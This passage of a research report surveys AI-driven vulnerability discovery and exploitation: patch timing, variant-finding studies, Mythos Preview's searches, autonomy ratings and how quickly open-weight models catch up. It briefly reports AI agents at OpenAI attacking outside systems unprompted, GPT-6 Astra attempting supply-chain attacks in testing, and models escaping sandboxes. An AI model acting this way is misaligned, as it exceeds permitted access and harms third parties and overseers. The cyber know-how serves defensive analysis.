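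Maintainers could also make the public change less revealing. PentesterLab (2026) points out that a small, tidy patch reveals the flaw very precisely, and suggests that maintainers might reorganise the surrounding code before the security release, or make a broader change that removes something an exploit would need. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works against current models. Broader changes are also harder to review and more likely to introduce mistakes.

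Microsoft has kept its monthly schedule for security updates but told customers to expect more frequent urgent updates outside it (*A note on this month's Patch Tuesday*, Microsoft, 2026). Because Windows code is private, holding fixes for the monthly release doesn't expose them early, but it gives others more time to find the same flaws independently.

### Installing fixes quickly without breaking things

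Companies delay patches mainly because they need to test them and because many updates require a restart. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws* reports a talk at the Infosecurity Europe conference by Kevin Jones, Bayer's head of information security. He said companies normally allow seven to ten days to go from testing a patch on a few isolated machines to installing it on internet-facing systems.

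Their caution is reasonable. Microsoft released fixes for about 1,000 flaws in September 2026 and then had to issue an emergency patch to repair what those updates had broken, according to Tom's Guide. India's computer emergency agency now expects organisations to patch internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already using them. Andrey Lukashenkov, of the vulnerability data company Vulners, told Infosecurity Magazine that such deadlines may encourage rushed fixes and are very hard for global companies to meet.

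Microsoft is trying to make installing updates quickly less risky. *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (Microsoft, 2026) describes hotpatching, which installs security fixes on Windows computers and servers without a restart. When an update goes wrong, Microsoft can often reverse only the change that caused the problem and keep the other fixes. If that change is itself a security fix, though, reversing it would presumably bring the flaw back.

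With these tools, a short delay should be enough for most office computers. A company could update 50 of its 1,000 machines on the first day, watch them overnight and then update the rest. Microsoft seems to agree. It no longer recommends that companies delay monthly updates by more than three days, according to IT之家's *微软回应称 Win11 安全未恶化，只是 AI 找出了更多漏洞* (2026).

### Deciding which fixes are urgent

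When a release contains hundreds of fixes, administrators need to know which affected systems to update first. Microsoft's Exploitability Index rates how likely each flaw is to be exploited. Of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's experiment, the index had rated 14 "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14, but only five of the other seven.

A crash is not an exploit, so this doesn't prove that the ratings are useless. But Mythos Preview also gained full control through one flaw rated "unlikely", the lowest category. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ratings, which reflect what human researchers can do, may need to change as such models become widely available.

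Ratings can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) told readers to ignore the rating for a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email server, because Zero Day Initiative had already given Microsoft working exploits for it. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) reports that Microsoft is testing another approach, grouping flaws by the kind of environment they affect. A company could then set aside fixes for features it doesn't use, without relying on a prediction about attackers.

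### Devices that cannot be patched quickly

Releasing fixes faster does little for equipment whose owners can't install them. Xiao and colleagues cite industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances as examples. Some of these must run without interruption, some can stop only during fixed maintenance periods, and others accept updates only from the manufacturer.

Suppose a factory can update a controller only once every 90 days, and fixes come out at random times. Each fix then waits an average of 45 days to be installed. If an exploit takes 30 days to develop from the fix, the controller is exposed to it for an average of 20 days. If it takes one day, the average is 44. Unlike the company with 1,000 computers, the factory can't make up the difference by patching faster.

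The fix may also have to pass through several organisations. Many phones and other devices run modified versions of the Linux kernel. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that security fixes often take dozens of days to reach these versions from the main kernel, and sometimes more than half a year because somebody overlooked them. If a printer manufacturer had copied Quillpost's code into its printers, Quillpost's public fix would also reveal the flaw in those printers, even if the manufacturer never released an update.

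For such devices, owners have to make the flaw harder to reach. A hospital that can't update a scanner this month, for example, can still limit its connections to the few computers that need it. Microsoft recommends taking unnecessary systems off the internet, dividing networks so that an intruder can't move freely between machines, and investing in detection. In the longer term, manufacturers can prevent many of these flaws by writing critical parts of their software in memory-safe languages, but that won't help equipment already in use.

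## Studies that use past flaws to find new ones

The fix for Quillpost may also help people find flaws that it doesn't repair, because a programmer who forgot one length check may have forgotten others. Searching for these similar flaws, known as variant finding or variant analysis, is the most direct way to use catalogued flaws to find uncatalogued ones.

### From one fix to a rule

The search begins with a person or a model stating the mistake as a rule, such as "check that a name fits before copying it". Ordinary software then lists every place in Quillpost that copies a name, and a model reads each one and flags it if the check seems to be missing. Finally, someone tries to confirm each flagged case, ideally by running the program.

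Suppose Quillpost copies names in 40 places and the model, working from one known flaw, flags six. Four are false alarms, because an earlier part of the program has already rejected long names in three of them and the fourth is in code that no longer runs. In the other two, a long name crashes the program. One is the variant Ben already found in the fax module, and the other is a new flaw in the address book, where nobody had looked.

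The wording of the rule strongly affects which code it flags. "Check document names before printing them" would miss the address book, while "check everything before copying it" might flag hundreds of harmless lines.

### Variants in real attacks

Human attackers were using variants well before AI agents could help. In 2019, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, began tracking zero-days detected in real attacks. Stone (2021), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, found that 6 of the 24 from 2020 were closely related to publicly known flaws. Stone (2022) counted at least 9 such cases among the 18 detected in 2022 by mid-June, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 among the 41 for the whole year. Eight of those 17 were variants of zero-days attackers had used in 2020 or 2021.

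The numbers are small, so the rise from 25% to 41% could be chance. Google also points out that defenders may have become better at recognising variants. Stone doubts that attackers used one of the six from 2020, a Firefox flaw. Still, a quarter or more of the zero-days caught in these years resembled flaws already on record.

Many variants survived because the original fix was too narrow. Between December 2018 and January 2020, one attacker exploited four flaws of the same type in Internet Explorer, using the same method each time. Microsoft's fix for the second flaw didn't stop the original proof of concept. A fix to an iPhone component checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. Developers fixed a flaw in Safari's browser engine in 2013 but accidentally reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were using it by 2022.

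### Big Sleep

Google Project Zero (2024) described an early attempt to automate the search. Big Sleep, an agent the team built with Google DeepMind, used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team thought finding variants of known flaws suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because a known flaw gives the model a definite theory to test.

The team ran its first large experiment on SQLite, a widely used database program. It gave the agent recent code changes of all kinds, except trivial ones and changes to documentation, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. The agent found an exploitable memory error. SQLite's developers fixed it the day they received the report, before the error had reached an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

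Big Sleep is only partly an example of variant finding, because the agent didn't start from a list of known flaws and the flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it was reading. It may be more accurate to say the change gave the agent a good place to start exploring. The team then failed to find the same flaw with a fuzzer in 150 hours of processor time, but still thought a fuzzer built specifically for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as the agent. The team didn't say how many changes the agent had reviewed to find this flaw.

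### How much a past fix helps

In *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the benefit of a past fix directly. They collected 770 Linux kernel fixes, each for a mistake that developers had also fixed somewhere else. They showed a model the affected function before and after the fix, separately. The model got credit only if it labelled the old version flawed and the new one safe, so random guessing would score 25%.

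The models judged the code by itself, with an earlier fix for the same kind of mistake, or with a short rule that a model had written from that fix.

| Model | Code alone | With an earlier fix | With a rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29% | 72% | 81% |
| Llama 4 | 17% | 64% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20% | 51% | 70% |
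| Llama 3.3 8B | 17% | 39% | 53% |

Four of the six models did worse than guessing when given only the code, mostly because they labelled too much of it as flawed. Adding an earlier fix helped every model, and adding a rule helped more. Wu and colleagues think the full fix distracts the model with irrelevant detail.

These are fairly weak models by the standards of late 2026. Stronger ones may gain less from a rule, just as the best agents on CVE-Bench had little left to gain from a catalogue description. The models in this test also did not have to find the right function among thousands.

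Wu and colleagues then applied 135 rules to the whole kernel. One rule was that code calling a certain function must check the result, because the function can fail. Kernel developers had already fixed missing checks of this kind 16 times. The software found 197 places that called the function, the model flagged 10 of them, and people confirmed four.

Across all the rules, the software listed 148,664 places to check, and Llama 4 flagged 22,568 of them. The researchers read a random sample of 400 flagged places and confirmed that 246 broke the rule, which suggests about 13,900 violations in total. Most of the 246 were not serious security flaws: 22 could make the kernel use an invalid memory address, 80 leaked memory or other resources, 85 were errors in the types of numbers, and the rest included code that was merely slow. The researchers confirmed violations by reading the code, which doesn't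 show that an attacker could reach them, and some were harmless because another part of the kernel dealt with the problem.

About 38% of the sampled hits were false alarms, compared with 8% in the earlier test. The model was probably about as accurate as before. In the test, half of the functions were safe, and the model wrongly flagged about 7% of those. In the kernel, nearly nine in ten of the listed places were probably safe, so a similar error rate produced far more false alarms for each real hit. The share of false alarms will rise in the same way for any search that moves from a balanced test to real software.

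### Confirming the hits by running the software

Reading 22,568 reports by hand is impractical, so later systems have tried to confirm hits automatically. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) started from 19,325 severe CVEs published since 2022, identified the fix for 2,710 of them, and used models to turn these fixes into 1,033 rules in several programming languages. The researchers searched 14 projects with the rules and gave the surviving hits to an agent, which built a working copy of each project and tried to trigger each suspected flaw.

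The agent rejected 1,099 of the 2,125 hits it examined, or 52%. For another 382, it argued from the code that the flaw was reachable but saw no sign of it when the program ran. The remaining 644 produced some direct evidence, such as a crash or a signal that an attacker's input had reached a dangerous operation. Only 62 met the strictest standard, a confirmed exploit. The agent did not examine another 808 hits, nearly all in the operating system FreeBSD, so the final numbers could have been higher.

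Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, required stronger proof. They studied more than 400 CVE reports and had models write 32 detectors, programs that search code for a type of mistake. Each time a detector flagged something, an agent tried to write a proof of concept and an exploit. An automatic check then tested whether the exploit crashed a service or gave the attacker something they didn't already have. For example, the check could hide a secret in a protected file and see whether the exploit returned it.

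The detectors flagged 17,574 places in 50 widely used open-source projects. The agent produced 1,212 proofs of concept and 510 exploits that passed the check. The whole search cost $2,828, or less than $6 per exploit.

| | *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* | *The History Is the Detector* | *Antiproof* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past flaws used | 1,910 fixes reviewed, plus groups of similar kernel fixes | 2,710 fixes | Over 400 CVE reports |
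| Software searched | Linux kernel | 14 projects | 50 projects |
| Places to check | 148,664 | 173,724 | 17,574 |
| Flagged by a model | 22,568 | 2,933 | Not reported |
| Confirmed | 246 of 400 sampled, by reading | 644 with evidence from running the software, including 62 exploits | 1,212 proofs of concept and 510 exploits |
| False alarms | 154 of 400 | 1,099 of 2,125 | Unknown |
| CVEs assigned | None reported | None reported | 12 |

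The false alarms in *Antiproof* are unknown because a failed attempt to exploit a flaw doesn't show that the flaw is absent.

The 510 exploits are the best evidence in the table that rules drawn from old flaws can be used to find new ones that matter. They include ways to run code on systems that train and serve AI models. But maintainers might accept far fewer than 510 as new vulnerabilities. Language models inferred from each project's documentation what an attacker could plausibly control, and maintainers may disagree with some of those assumptions. Shakevsky and colleagues had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure. The 12 CVEs are a low estimate because that process was still under way.

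Shakevsky and colleagues found at least three flaws that somebody else had already reported but whose CVE entries were not yet public.

### What the rules miss

Antiproof also detected 64 of 66 known flaws, while agents that simply read the code for half an hour found 37 to 39 on average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it isn't clear that the researchers excluded the test flaws when they refined the detectors. The 400 CVE reports concerned the same projects as the test, and the researchers refined each detector until it caught every known flaw it was meant to catch.

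The detectors seem to overlook a lot. In the search of the 50 projects, they flagged nothing in Kubernetes and TensorFlow, which together have more than ten million lines of code. It is much more likely that the detectors didn't suit these projects than that the projects have no flaws.

*The History Is the Detector* gives a more direct measurement. Wu and colleagues checked an old version of Pillow, an image library for the Python programming language, for 21 flaws that became public later. Only five reached the model. Fourteen were never on the list of places to check, eight of them because no rule covered that type of mistake, and a filter meant to save money discarded two more. In ten runs, the model reported four of the five at least once, but a typical run reported only one.

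The ten runs flagged 243 different places. Wu and colleagues also used capture-recapture to estimate that the system could flag about 302 in total, so the runs had found about 80% of the places it could flag. This estimate doesn't account for the 16 known flaws that never reached the model.

Rules did better on wolfSSL, an encryption library for small devices. In an old version with 64 flaws that developers later fixed, OpenAI's small GPT-5 mini model found 33 using the rules. Three other systems, which used much stronger models but not these rules, found 22, 15 and 3. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rule-based system reported 103 places, about twice as many as any of the others, and a report counted as a success if it named the right function, even for the wrong reason. Some of the rules may also have come from the same wolfSSL flaws, since the CVEs they were based on include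 some from 2026.

The rules missed eight flaws that the other systems found, even after Wu and colleagues added a second model. No system found 21 of the 64 flaws. In one of these, wolfSSL could encrypt more than one message with a number that should be used only once. A rule that checks one line of code can't match such a flaw because no single line looks wrong.

Variant finding is therefore good for finding more examples of the kinds of mistake already in the catalogue. It helps little with kinds that nobody has recorded. To find those, an agent has to reason about what the program is supposed to do.

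### Research papers as a source

A research paper can also lead to the discovery of new flaws, for example by describing a kind of mistake that no catalogue entry mentions. People already find flaws this way. Google suggests that published research is one reason different researchers and attackers increasingly find the same flaws, because it gives many readers similar ideas.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defences for image classifiers, a security task that researchers normally do themselves. An attacker can fool a classifier by changing a picture slightly, perhaps so that it labels a cat as a truck, and many researchers have proposed defences against this.

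The agent broke 75% of defences written like homework exercises but only 13% of real ones. With a stronger model, it broke more of the real defences (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), which is a good reason not to judge an agent's ability by simplified tasks. The results date from March 2025, so current agents may well do much better.

These results compare two kinds of defence, so they don't show how much an agent gains from reading papers. A proper test would run the same agent on the same code with and without a paper, using papers too new for the model to have memorized.

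The kernel experiment, in which an earlier fix raised scores by 22 to 47 percentage points, is only a rough guide to what such a test would find. A fix identifies a particular mistake in particular code, whereas an agent given a paper would have to understand a more general idea and work out where it applies. This is harder but could lead to flaws that no existing rule covers.

### Fixing the whole class of mistake

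Stone calls a fix correct if it completely stops exploitation of the flaw, and comprehensive if it also covers every variant. Quillpost's new line may be correct, but it is not comprehensive while the fax module and the address book have the same flaw. A better repair would put the length check inside the function that copies names, so that it covers all 40 places and any that the author adds later.

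Narrow fixes were still leaving software open to attack in 2026. Shakevsky and colleagues describe a flaw in a remote-login program that let attackers take full control of more than 212,000 internet-exposed devices. Four weeks later, a second flaw, which relied on a weakness in the fix, became public.

The usual test of a fix is whether the proof of concept stops working, but a narrow fix can easily pass it. Wu and colleagues had a model write fixes for 23 flaws. In every case, the proof of concept failed with the fix in place and worked again without it. This shows that each fix blocked the input it was tested on, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show the repair was complete. Searching the code again for the underlying mistake would be a useful second test.

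It is best to do this search before publishing the fix, because anyone who reads the fix can derive the same rule and search for variants too. However, users of the flawed version remain exposed while the maintainer searches. If attackers are already using the flaw, it probably makes sense to release a narrow fix immediately and the rest as soon as possible. Otherwise a short delay seems worthwhile, and the search needn't cost much. One pass over Pillow with all the rules cost about $161 using GPT-5 mini, although confirming the hits would have added to the cost.

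Maintainers have one advantage over attackers in this search, because they can often add a missing check without establishing whether anyone could have exploited its absence, while an attacker has to find a variant that is exploitable. Adding checks for 22,568 reports at once would be too much work, but it is realistic for the few dozen places that a single rule might flag in a project like Quillpost.

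The maintainer can also run the rule on every later change, along with a test based on the original proof of concept. Stone estimated that more comprehensive fixes and tests of this kind could have prevented at least half of the zero-days detected in attacks in the first half of 2022. Such a test might have caught the 2016 mistake in Safari's engine before it reached users.

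## Searches of real software for unknown flaws

An agent looking for an unrecorded kind of mistake in a program has no catalogue entry, fix or rule to guide its search. Several companies have run such searches on a large scale since early 2026.

### Why an unknown flaw is good evidence

A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had described before the model's training data ended. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, give this as a reason for moving away from tests on old flaws. When they asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

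Finding a flaw with no catalogue entry does not quite prove that a model inferred it. The flaw may appear in an old bug report, or in the fix to another copy of the same code, and the model may have been trained on that text.

A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many flaws the agent missed. If it reports ten flaws in Quillpost and nine are real, those nine could be three quarters of the program's flaws (if it has 12) or less than 5% (if it has 200).

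Most published results also come from companies that sell the model or a product built on it, and these companies can choose which searches to describe.

### Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's April 2026 set-up, researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be and ran the program to check. It then either reported a flaw with a proof of concept or reported that it had found none. Each copy of the model focused on a different file so that the copies wouldn't all find the same flaw, and a final copy filtered out trivial reports. In almost all cases, nobody intervened after the first request.

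The broadest test covered about 7,000 entry points (places where outside data enters a program) in roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Each model had one run per entry point, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the lowest step 150 to 175 times, the next about 100 times, and the third only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the lowest two steps and a handful on the next two, and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

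This result is more informative than most because it includes the number of tries. Mythos Preview caused a crash at about one entry point in 12 and gained full control at about one in 700. The crashes may come from fewer than 600 distinct flaws, since several entry points can lead to the same faulty code.

Another comparison, on Firefox, measured exploitation rather than discovery. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which Mozilla fixed in the next version. It turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times. These numbers count successful attempts, so one easily exploited flaw could account for many of the 181. The test also left out the browser's sandbox.

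Anthropic says it didn't specifically train the model for any of this. It attributes the improvement to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but this understates the cost of finding such a flaw, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If "several dozen" means about 40, the average cost per finding was at most about $500.

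The new findings also suggest that the decline in discoveries that Ozment and Schechter saw in OpenBSD in 2006 was partly due to the limits of the people and tools searching for flaws.

Most of the flaws Anthropic described are memory errors, partly because existing software can detect these errors reliably. Every one of 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had reported earlier turned out to be real. False alarms are probably more common for flaws that cause no crash.

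### A harmless choice that became a vulnerability

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in FFmpeg, a free software library that many services use to process video. In one common video format, each frame consists of numbered slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The code that added support for the format in 2003 used one number in this table to mean "no slice here yet". A real slice could in principle have the same number, but frames in ordinary videos have only a handful of slices, far too few to reach it.

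A 2010 reorganisation of the code turned the choice into a vulnerability. After that, a specially made video could include a slice with the reserved number, causing FFmpeg to mistake an empty position for part of the picture and write outside the memory set aside for the data.

To find this flaw, the model had to connect what the reserved number meant, how high slice numbers could go, and what the newer code did when the two matched. None of these facts looks like a security problem alone. To notice the flaw, a reviewer of the 2010 change would have needed to know about a choice made seven years earlier. This is similar to Swanson's fish oil discovery, except that the model could run FFmpeg to test its guess.

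People and fuzzers had missed the flaw for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world. Fuzzers probably missed it because random changes to an ordinary video would almost never produce enough slices. But Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The discovery is good evidence that a model can infer an unlisted vulnerability from scattered facts, but much weaker evidence that it can infer an unlisted exploit.

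### Checking claims about secret flaws

When Anthropic published its assessment, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the company had found, so it couldn't describe the rest. It offered two kinds of support for its claim to have found thousands of other serious vulnerabilities.

Security professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 vulnerability reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic calculated that, if this held for all its findings, it had more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. That extrapolation is doubtful because the company sent its most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were not a random sample. Agreement may also have been higher if the reviewers saw the model's ratings before giving their own.

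The other was a set of 15 hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can recover a file from its hash or, in practice, make a different file with the same hash. Anthropic published hashes of its secret reports and proofs of concept, and promised to release each file within 135 days of telling the affected party about the flaw. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had the file in April.

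Until the release, outsiders cannot tell from a hash what the file contains. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the file could even be empty. Anthropic also chose which files to include, so even if all 15 turn out to be as described, they will confirm only those examples, not the thousands of others.

The best support for the larger claim came later. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects by late May and identified 23,019 issues, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Anthropic and six outside firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged over 90% to be real. If the same share of the unchecked ones were real, the total would be about 5,600. Confirmation from the code's owner is even stronger evidence. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single Firefox release included fixes for 271 flaws found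 by Mythos Preview.

### What other searches found

OpenAI published a similar list in June 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). It said its programme had helped find 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD, 24 ways for an ordinary user to gain greater privileges on Linux, and a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. The list doesn't include the number of attempts, so it doesn't show how OpenAI's models compare with Mythos Preview.

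Palo Alto Networks has reported the largest count from a security vendor. According to Network World in August, the company's system, which combines several AI models, found 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects within two months, and 99.4% of them were not in public databases. The system confirms its own findings by running a proof of concept, so confirmation doesn't mean that a maintainer agreed. Maintainers may also have known about some of the flaws without listing them. Another reason for caution is that the company presented the figures alongside a new product that blocks attacks on unpatched software.

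Only 8% of these flaws were the kind that fuzzers are good at finding. Most of the rest were logic errors, and in Python projects up to 60% were errors in access control. If the figures are roughly right, AI searches are finding a large class of flaws that don't cause crashes, and the memory errors in Anthropic's examples represent only part of what these searches find.

Palo Alto Networks also compared individual models. Model A found 235 vulnerabilities, 185 of them unique to it, and Model D found 139, 93 of them unique, so the two had at most 46 in common. With that overlap, the capture-recapture formula gives an estimated total of 235 × 139 / 46, or about 710, and the two models together would have found fewer than half. With a smaller overlap, they would have found an even lower share. The total is uncertain because the models may not search independently. Still, running Model D as well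 as Model A would have added at least 93 vulnerabilities, an increase of about 40%, so a defender who uses only one model misses many vulnerabilities that an attacker could find with another.

Cheaper models can also find unknown flaws. The security firm Forescout tested 50 models in 2026, including commercial, open-source and underground ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine, all of them completed its vulnerability research tasks and half could build working exploits. A year earlier, 55% had failed basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed to build an exploit. DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, completed all the test tasks for less than $0.70.

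Forescout also found four new flaws in OpenNDS, which runs sign-in pages for public Wi-Fi networks. The result is small but useful, because one of the flaws was in code that Forescout's own researchers had already analysed by hand without noticing it.

Some vendors think the software and instructions around a model matter more than the model itself. Techzine's *No Mythos, no problem* describes how Hadrian, a Dutch security company, found hundreds of issues in open-source applications within hours. Hadrian used ordinary models in a structured process, with separate agents to look for flaws and review the results. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Drew Dennison of Semgrep, which makes code-checking tools, says the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests were between a model with a bare request and one with a good set-up. In one of those tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 narrowly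 beat Anthropic's public models at detecting a common access-control mistake and cost about $0.17 per flaw.

This may be true of finding flaws, but it is much less plausible for exploiting them. In Anthropic's Firefox test, changing the model raised the number of successful attempts from 2 to 181. Dennison also distinguished between the two abilities, and said in July that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at generating exploits.

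Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that AISLE, another security company, claims to have outperformed Mythos in several tests. The claim is about AISLE's own product, so it is weak evidence until someone else repeats the tests.

### Rating autonomy and correctness

These results are hard to compare because the companies count different things and give their agents different amounts of help. Lbath and colleagues put the systems on one scale by rating how much of the work each leaves to people.

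| Level | What the system can do |
| --- | --- |
| A0 | Nothing in the task |
| A1 | Advise a person, who performs every action |
| A2 | Carry out specific steps that a person sets |
| A3 | Plan and run the task, but with a person to prepare each target or help when it gets stuck |
| A4 | Complete the task on a given target without help |
| A5 | Choose its own targets and work across many of them for long periods |

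A separate grade measures correctness. C0 means most results are wrong, and C1 means most are right. C2 means results are as reliable as an expert's, or about 90% correct where nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 means the same reliability in code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years. A system reaches an autonomy level only if most of its results at that level are correct.

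The review applied both scales to four tasks: finding flaws, confirming them, writing patches and checking patches. It rated each task separately for systems inside a lab, systems for selected partners, public systems and open-weight models. In 14 of the 16 combinations, systems had reached at least A4 on real software by November 2026. The two exceptions were writing and checking patches with open-weight models.

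The dates for finding flaws show how quickly this happened.

| Standard reached | First system | First open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help, most results correct (A4, C1) | June 2025 | April 2026 |
| No help, as reliable as an expert (A4, C2) | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| The same in heavily examined code (A4, C3) | May 2026 | Not yet |
| Chooses its own targets (A5, C1) | July 2026 | Not yet |

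The June 2025 date is based on XBOW, a commercial agent. Bug bounty programmes judged 72% of its 886 closed reports genuine, although XBOW's staff had reviewed the reports before sending them. The August date is based on an agent for Android apps that had 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed, and the May 2026 date is based on Mythos Preview. The A5 rating is based on an incident in which agents being evaluated at OpenAI attacked outside companies' systems without being told to.

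Some of these ratings depend on judgement. Language models did most of the scoring. When two of the researchers first rated the 16 combinations themselves, they agreed with the models' autonomy level for only 10. Agreement rose to 15 after the researchers clarified the rules and the models rescored everything.

The correctness grade also favours cautious systems. An agent that reports only two obvious flaws in a program with 50 can get a perfect score. And the best systems' reports aren't typical of those maintainers receive. Among the projects in the review, the share of reports that were confirmed ranged from about 5% for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, in 2025 to 97% for wolfSSL. But by October 2026, curl's maintainer was describing a high volume of high-quality reports.

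### Models released since September 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety framework. This level applies to a model that can independently find and exploit zero-days across many well-defended systems (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*). Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had exploited 18 of 41 flaws to run arbitrary code in spring (Gooding, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*). Because no model can score higher than Astra on this benchmark, searches for unknown flaws are now more important for measuring stronger models.

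In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased research model had developed against Chrome, Safari, Android's lock screen, Windows and Linux. The effects ranged from crashing a Windows machine remotely to running code on a Linux machine without any action by its user. These tasks were harder than the spring tests on a browser engine alone, since they involved several steps and needed little or no action by the victim. But they are selected successes, so they don't show how often the model fails.

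Anthropic then released Mythos 5.2 in November. The company says the model is better at finding vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, less likely to escape its sandbox (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### How soon open-weight models follow

In recorded searches of real software, open-weight models reached A4 about 10 months after the first system did when judged by the lower standard of correctness, and about 14 months after when judged by the higher one. Lbath and colleagues treat these delays as upper limits because a model may have the ability for months before anyone uses it on real software and publishes the result.

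Giving different models the same tasks avoids this problem and suggests a shorter delay. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On short cyber tasks, the model matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against a whole network, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models from most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Lbath and colleagues estimated an average delay of about 8 months across 12 security benchmarks, with a plausible range of 5 to 10.

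AISI warned that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close in August. In a comparison that Anthropic ran and Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM-5.3 developed complete browser-engine exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dennison's statement that no open-weight model was close at generating exploits was therefore out of date within about a month, at least for this type of target.

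Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai trained its model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, where the best agent had reached 22% in 2025. Specialised training may let a developer catch up in cyber tasks without catching up in everything else.

Open-weight models also cost less to run. AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. For the same money, an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model.

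The gap may have widened again since September. Kimi K3, another open-weight model, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, compared with the 100% reported for Astra. Any difference in set-up between the two tests is unlikely to explain such a large difference in scores. If the usual delay of four to eight months holds, an open-weight model comparable to Astra would appear between January and May 2027. It could take longer because Astra's lead over earlier models is unusually large.

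Even a delay of several months gives defenders little time. In a large sample of coordinated disclosures, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Suppose a company with early access to a restricted model finds and reports 1,000 flaws on the first day. If an open-weight model of similar ability appears four months later, several hundred of those flaws could still be unfixed, and many users would not yet have installed the available fixes.

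## What records of real attacks show

Attackers can use many of the same models as researchers, so by late 2026 their attacks ought to show some sign of AI use. In a few cases, investigators have found such evidence in an attacker's tools. Catalogues of exploited flaws cover far more attacks but almost never record which tools the attacker used.

### Cases in which attackers used AI

The best-known case became public in May 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who had a zero-day exploit for a popular open-source program that administrators use to manage computers through a web page. The criminals planned to attack many targets at once. Their exploit skipped the second step of a two-step login, though they still needed a valid password.

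The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written an exception into the login check that relied on something it shouldn't have. The flaw causes no crash, like the Quillpost flaw that lets one employee print another's documents, so a fuzzer is unlikely to find it.

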